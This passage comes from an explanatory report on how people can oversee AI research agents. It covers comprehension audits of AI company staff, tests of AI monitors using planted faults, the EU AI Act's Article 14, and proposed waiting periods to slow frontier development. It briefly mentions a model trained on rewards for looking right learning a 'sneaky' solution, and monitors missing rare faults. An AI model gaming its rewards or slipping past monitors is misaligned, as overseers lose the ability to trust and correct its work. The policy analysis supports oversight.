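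The researchers could reward correct solutions because they had an answer key. Without one, a developer who rewards solutions for looking right may accidentally train the sneaky version. So this remedy works best on tasks that are already fairly easy to check, though a model trained on them might also show its work clearly on harder ones.

### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether an AI company's staff understand their work, as well as testing the work itself. In a comprehension audit, independent experts choose something the staff have produced, such as a finished experiment or a change to how the company trains its models, and ask the people responsible to explain it. Whoever directed the agent runs and accepted the results has to answer for all of the work, even if it took hundreds of runs.

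The auditors study the work before they notify the team, then hold the meeting at short notice so that nobody can cram. The meeting might last up to 90 minutes. Staff can use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer questions. At least one of them has to know the answer on every important point, and they have to say if they learned it only after the work was finished.

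They need a deep understanding of the design, how the software behaves and the process they followed, including why they made the main decisions. Good familiarity with the findings and the analysis of results is enough. They don't have to explain why a model behaves as it does any better than the rest of the field can.

There are three grades:

- A team passes if it shows acceptable understanding of everything the auditors examine.
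- It gets a conditional pass, with a deadline to improve, if the gap is in a less important part of the work or if someone who understood that part has left.
- It fails if it has one critical gap, or a pattern of weak understanding in an important part.

After a failed audit, the company has to stop releasing any system that depends on the work, even for internal use, until the auditors confirm the team has closed the gap. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses its authority to release anything and has to withdraw the affected releases. A team can appeal, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal. Failing an audit should not count against anyone in a performance review, because staff who feared punishment would have more reason to cheat.

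These audits need far fewer samples than reading runs does, because each audit covers a large piece of work and the failures they look for are more common. If 10 percent of a laboratory's projects would fail, 22 random audits give a 90 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If 5 percent would fail, the same chance requires 45 audits. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial with 22 audits would take two auditors about three months, or about 1,000 hours in total, plus about 150 hours of staff time.

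An audit finds gaps in understanding, though, not faults. A team could explain a badly chosen experiment perfectly and still pass, because the grading rules don't count errors of scientific judgment as failures. In the model, an audit tests whether reviewers know enough for *s* to be as high as the company assumes.

No AI company has tried these audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if a trial found no gaps in the staff's understanding, nobody could tell whether there were none or the audits were too weak to find them.

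The estimate of 150 hours also leaves out the extra time staff would spend understanding work they now approve quickly, which is probably the largest burden. A reviewer who spends 12 minutes on each change can get through 40 in an eight-hour day. If passing an audit required 30 minutes for each, the same reviewer would get through 16, and the company would have to hire more people or accept less work from its agents.

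Bodkin and colleagues would reply that approving work without understanding it is meaningless, so the company loses only the appearance of review. But a company that slowed down alone could fall behind its competitors and would be tempted to weaken the audits. They think the best protection is a law that holds competing companies to the same standards.

### Understanding the checker instead of the work

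A more basic objection is that people don't need to understand the work if they understand what checks it. Mathematicians already rely on this when they accept a Lean proof that nobody can explain. Something similar is happening with code. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher known online as roon, who wrote that staff have "really no choice but to ask another astra" to read the first one's output. They also mention Recursive, a startup that aims to automate AI research and uses automated review to catch cheating, although it accepts that making this safe is an unsolved problem.

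They answer that AI review can't replace human understanding until someone has shown that the review is adequate. They add that people still have to understand the checking system's code.

The objection is convincing for a proof checker, because its rules are exact and experts can examine all of its small kernel. An AI monitor has no such rules, and experts can't read its weights, so a company has to judge it by testing it. If a monitor catches 59 out of 59 planted faults, the company can be 95 percent confident that it catches at least 95 percent of faults like those. But inventing realistic faults takes a good understanding of the work. A reliable monitor can greatly reduce how much of the work people need to understand, though some of them still have to know the subject well enough to tell what it should look for.

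### The EU's rule on human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what a system can and can't do, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop the system. Gaube and colleagues describe the purpose of this oversight as reducing the risks that technical safeguards can't remove.

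These requirements do not apply yet, because the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems in June 2026. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products such as medical devices or lifts. If developers keep releasing new models every few months, several generations will be replaced before then.

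In the model, Article 14 should raise *s* by requiring that overseers can understand the system, and limit harm by requiring that they can stop it. But Bodkin and colleagues note that the article doesn't clearly specify how much understanding is enough. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real power to do so. For example, a hospital could give an overseer a stop button but assign them 500 scans a day, too many to check carefully.

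A more serious problem, according to Gardhouse and colleagues, is that the article may not cover many AI agents. A system usually counts as high-risk only if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its maker intends it for one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. A general programming agent might be in neither group, even if it can do a lot of damage. They also argue that the Act's approach to oversight suits agents badly, because companies build agents to work largely without people.

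The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for developers of models that pose systemic risks. These rules cover some of the agents that Article 14 misses, but they apply to the model's developer, while the company that uses the agent chooses the agent's tools and permissions.

Article 14 could still work for fast systems if oversight doesn't require one person to watch every decision. Gaube and colleagues describe three layers of oversight. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct individual reports as they arrive, a developer might look for declining accuracy across thousands of scans, and a compliance officer might order the developer to retrain the system. Only the radiologist has to keep up with the system case by case. This division of work is effective when a fault shows up in the overall figures, but a fault that occurs in 1 run in 10,000 probably won't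 show up there.

### Slower development

The remedies so far are meant to reduce the work or the harm, while slower development gives people more time. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the improvement of AI models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He was also the first author of the 2016 paper that introduced scalable oversight.

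In November, Amodei (2026) followed with an outline for US legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Its most specific measure is a waiting period, which Lifland (2026) quotes at length in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. After training a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make later frontier models more capable. A government agency could extend the wait substantially.

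The aim is to prevent AI systems from building their own successors, generation after generation, without any person understanding what they are doing. Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. The commitment, quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), covers the first 14 days after the company trains a model that advances the frontier. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that this wait could grow.

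In the model, the 120,000 hours of reading would take about 240 people to finish in 90 days, 365 in 60 days and more than 1,500 in 14 days. The wait applies only to using a new AI model to build better ones, so customers might encounter its faults before reviewers had finished.

Several critics think these waits are much too short. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays would be this short because researchers could keep using the previous model, which would be only slightly worse. In September, Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

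Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model, so the two sets of estimates aren't independent. Lifland also calls the estimates highly uncertain.

Even if the waiting period delayed superintelligence by only four months, it would give evaluators 60 days with each new model before that model helped to build the next one. If they found a serious fault in that time, the company could fix it before the model passed it on to the next one. Lifland supports the waiting period and thinks even Anthropic's 14 days are useful practice, but wants it to be longer.

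Other critics want development to stop. Häggström compares the situation to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the safe choice is to stop the car, not slow down. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the technology has great benefits, and developers can build it safely.

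### What slowing down costs, and who pays

Delaying AI also harms people who would have benefited from it sooner. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI speeds up medical research as much as Amodei expects, a delay of a few months could lead to deaths. Whether a delay prevents more harm than it causes depends on how likely a serious failure is without it, which nobody has measured.

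Companies also lose time. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 staff to safety work and that Amodei called a six-week delay to its next model "very substantial". VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, describe it as a delay to pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. In Lifland's model, such a delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks that figure is slightly too low. If it is roughly right, a company can make a large sacrifice that gives the world almost no extra time, although the additional safety staff may still help.

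The most prominent political objection is that the rules would protect the companies asking for them. VandeHei and Allen report that David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Sacks argues that a large laboratory can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, especially if it makes a single family of models, but that this can't work for the many small custom models businesses use. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said the fears about AI were "becoming a panic".

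The argument about fixed costs is a strong objection to some of these remedies. A comprehension audit takes about 45 hours of an auditor's time, which would hardly affect a company with thousands of staff but might affect one with ten. Bodkin and colleagues aim their proposal at the leading laboratories and accept that it may be difficult to extend to others.

The argument is weaker against the waiting period, because a company that adapts an existing model for a customer isn't training a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities. The burden would fall mainly on the companies in the lead. Other parts of Amodei's plan would also be strange choices for a company seeking protection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that complying with the rules should not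 shield a company from lawsuits. Anthropic might still gain, since large companies might find mandatory testing easier to afford than small ones.

Exempting small models would answer much of Sacks's objection, but VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about those models too, because people can download and customise them in ways that leave few safeguards.

VandeHei and Allen describe a memo in which OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, call for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with companies proving their safeguards before they cross each threshold. Altman and Brockman warn that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond people's control if it is "vastly beyond our understanding". In the model, such limits would cap the expertise gap and stop *s* from falling further. Enforcing them would require measuring how much more a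 system knows than the people checking it, which gets harder as the gap grows.
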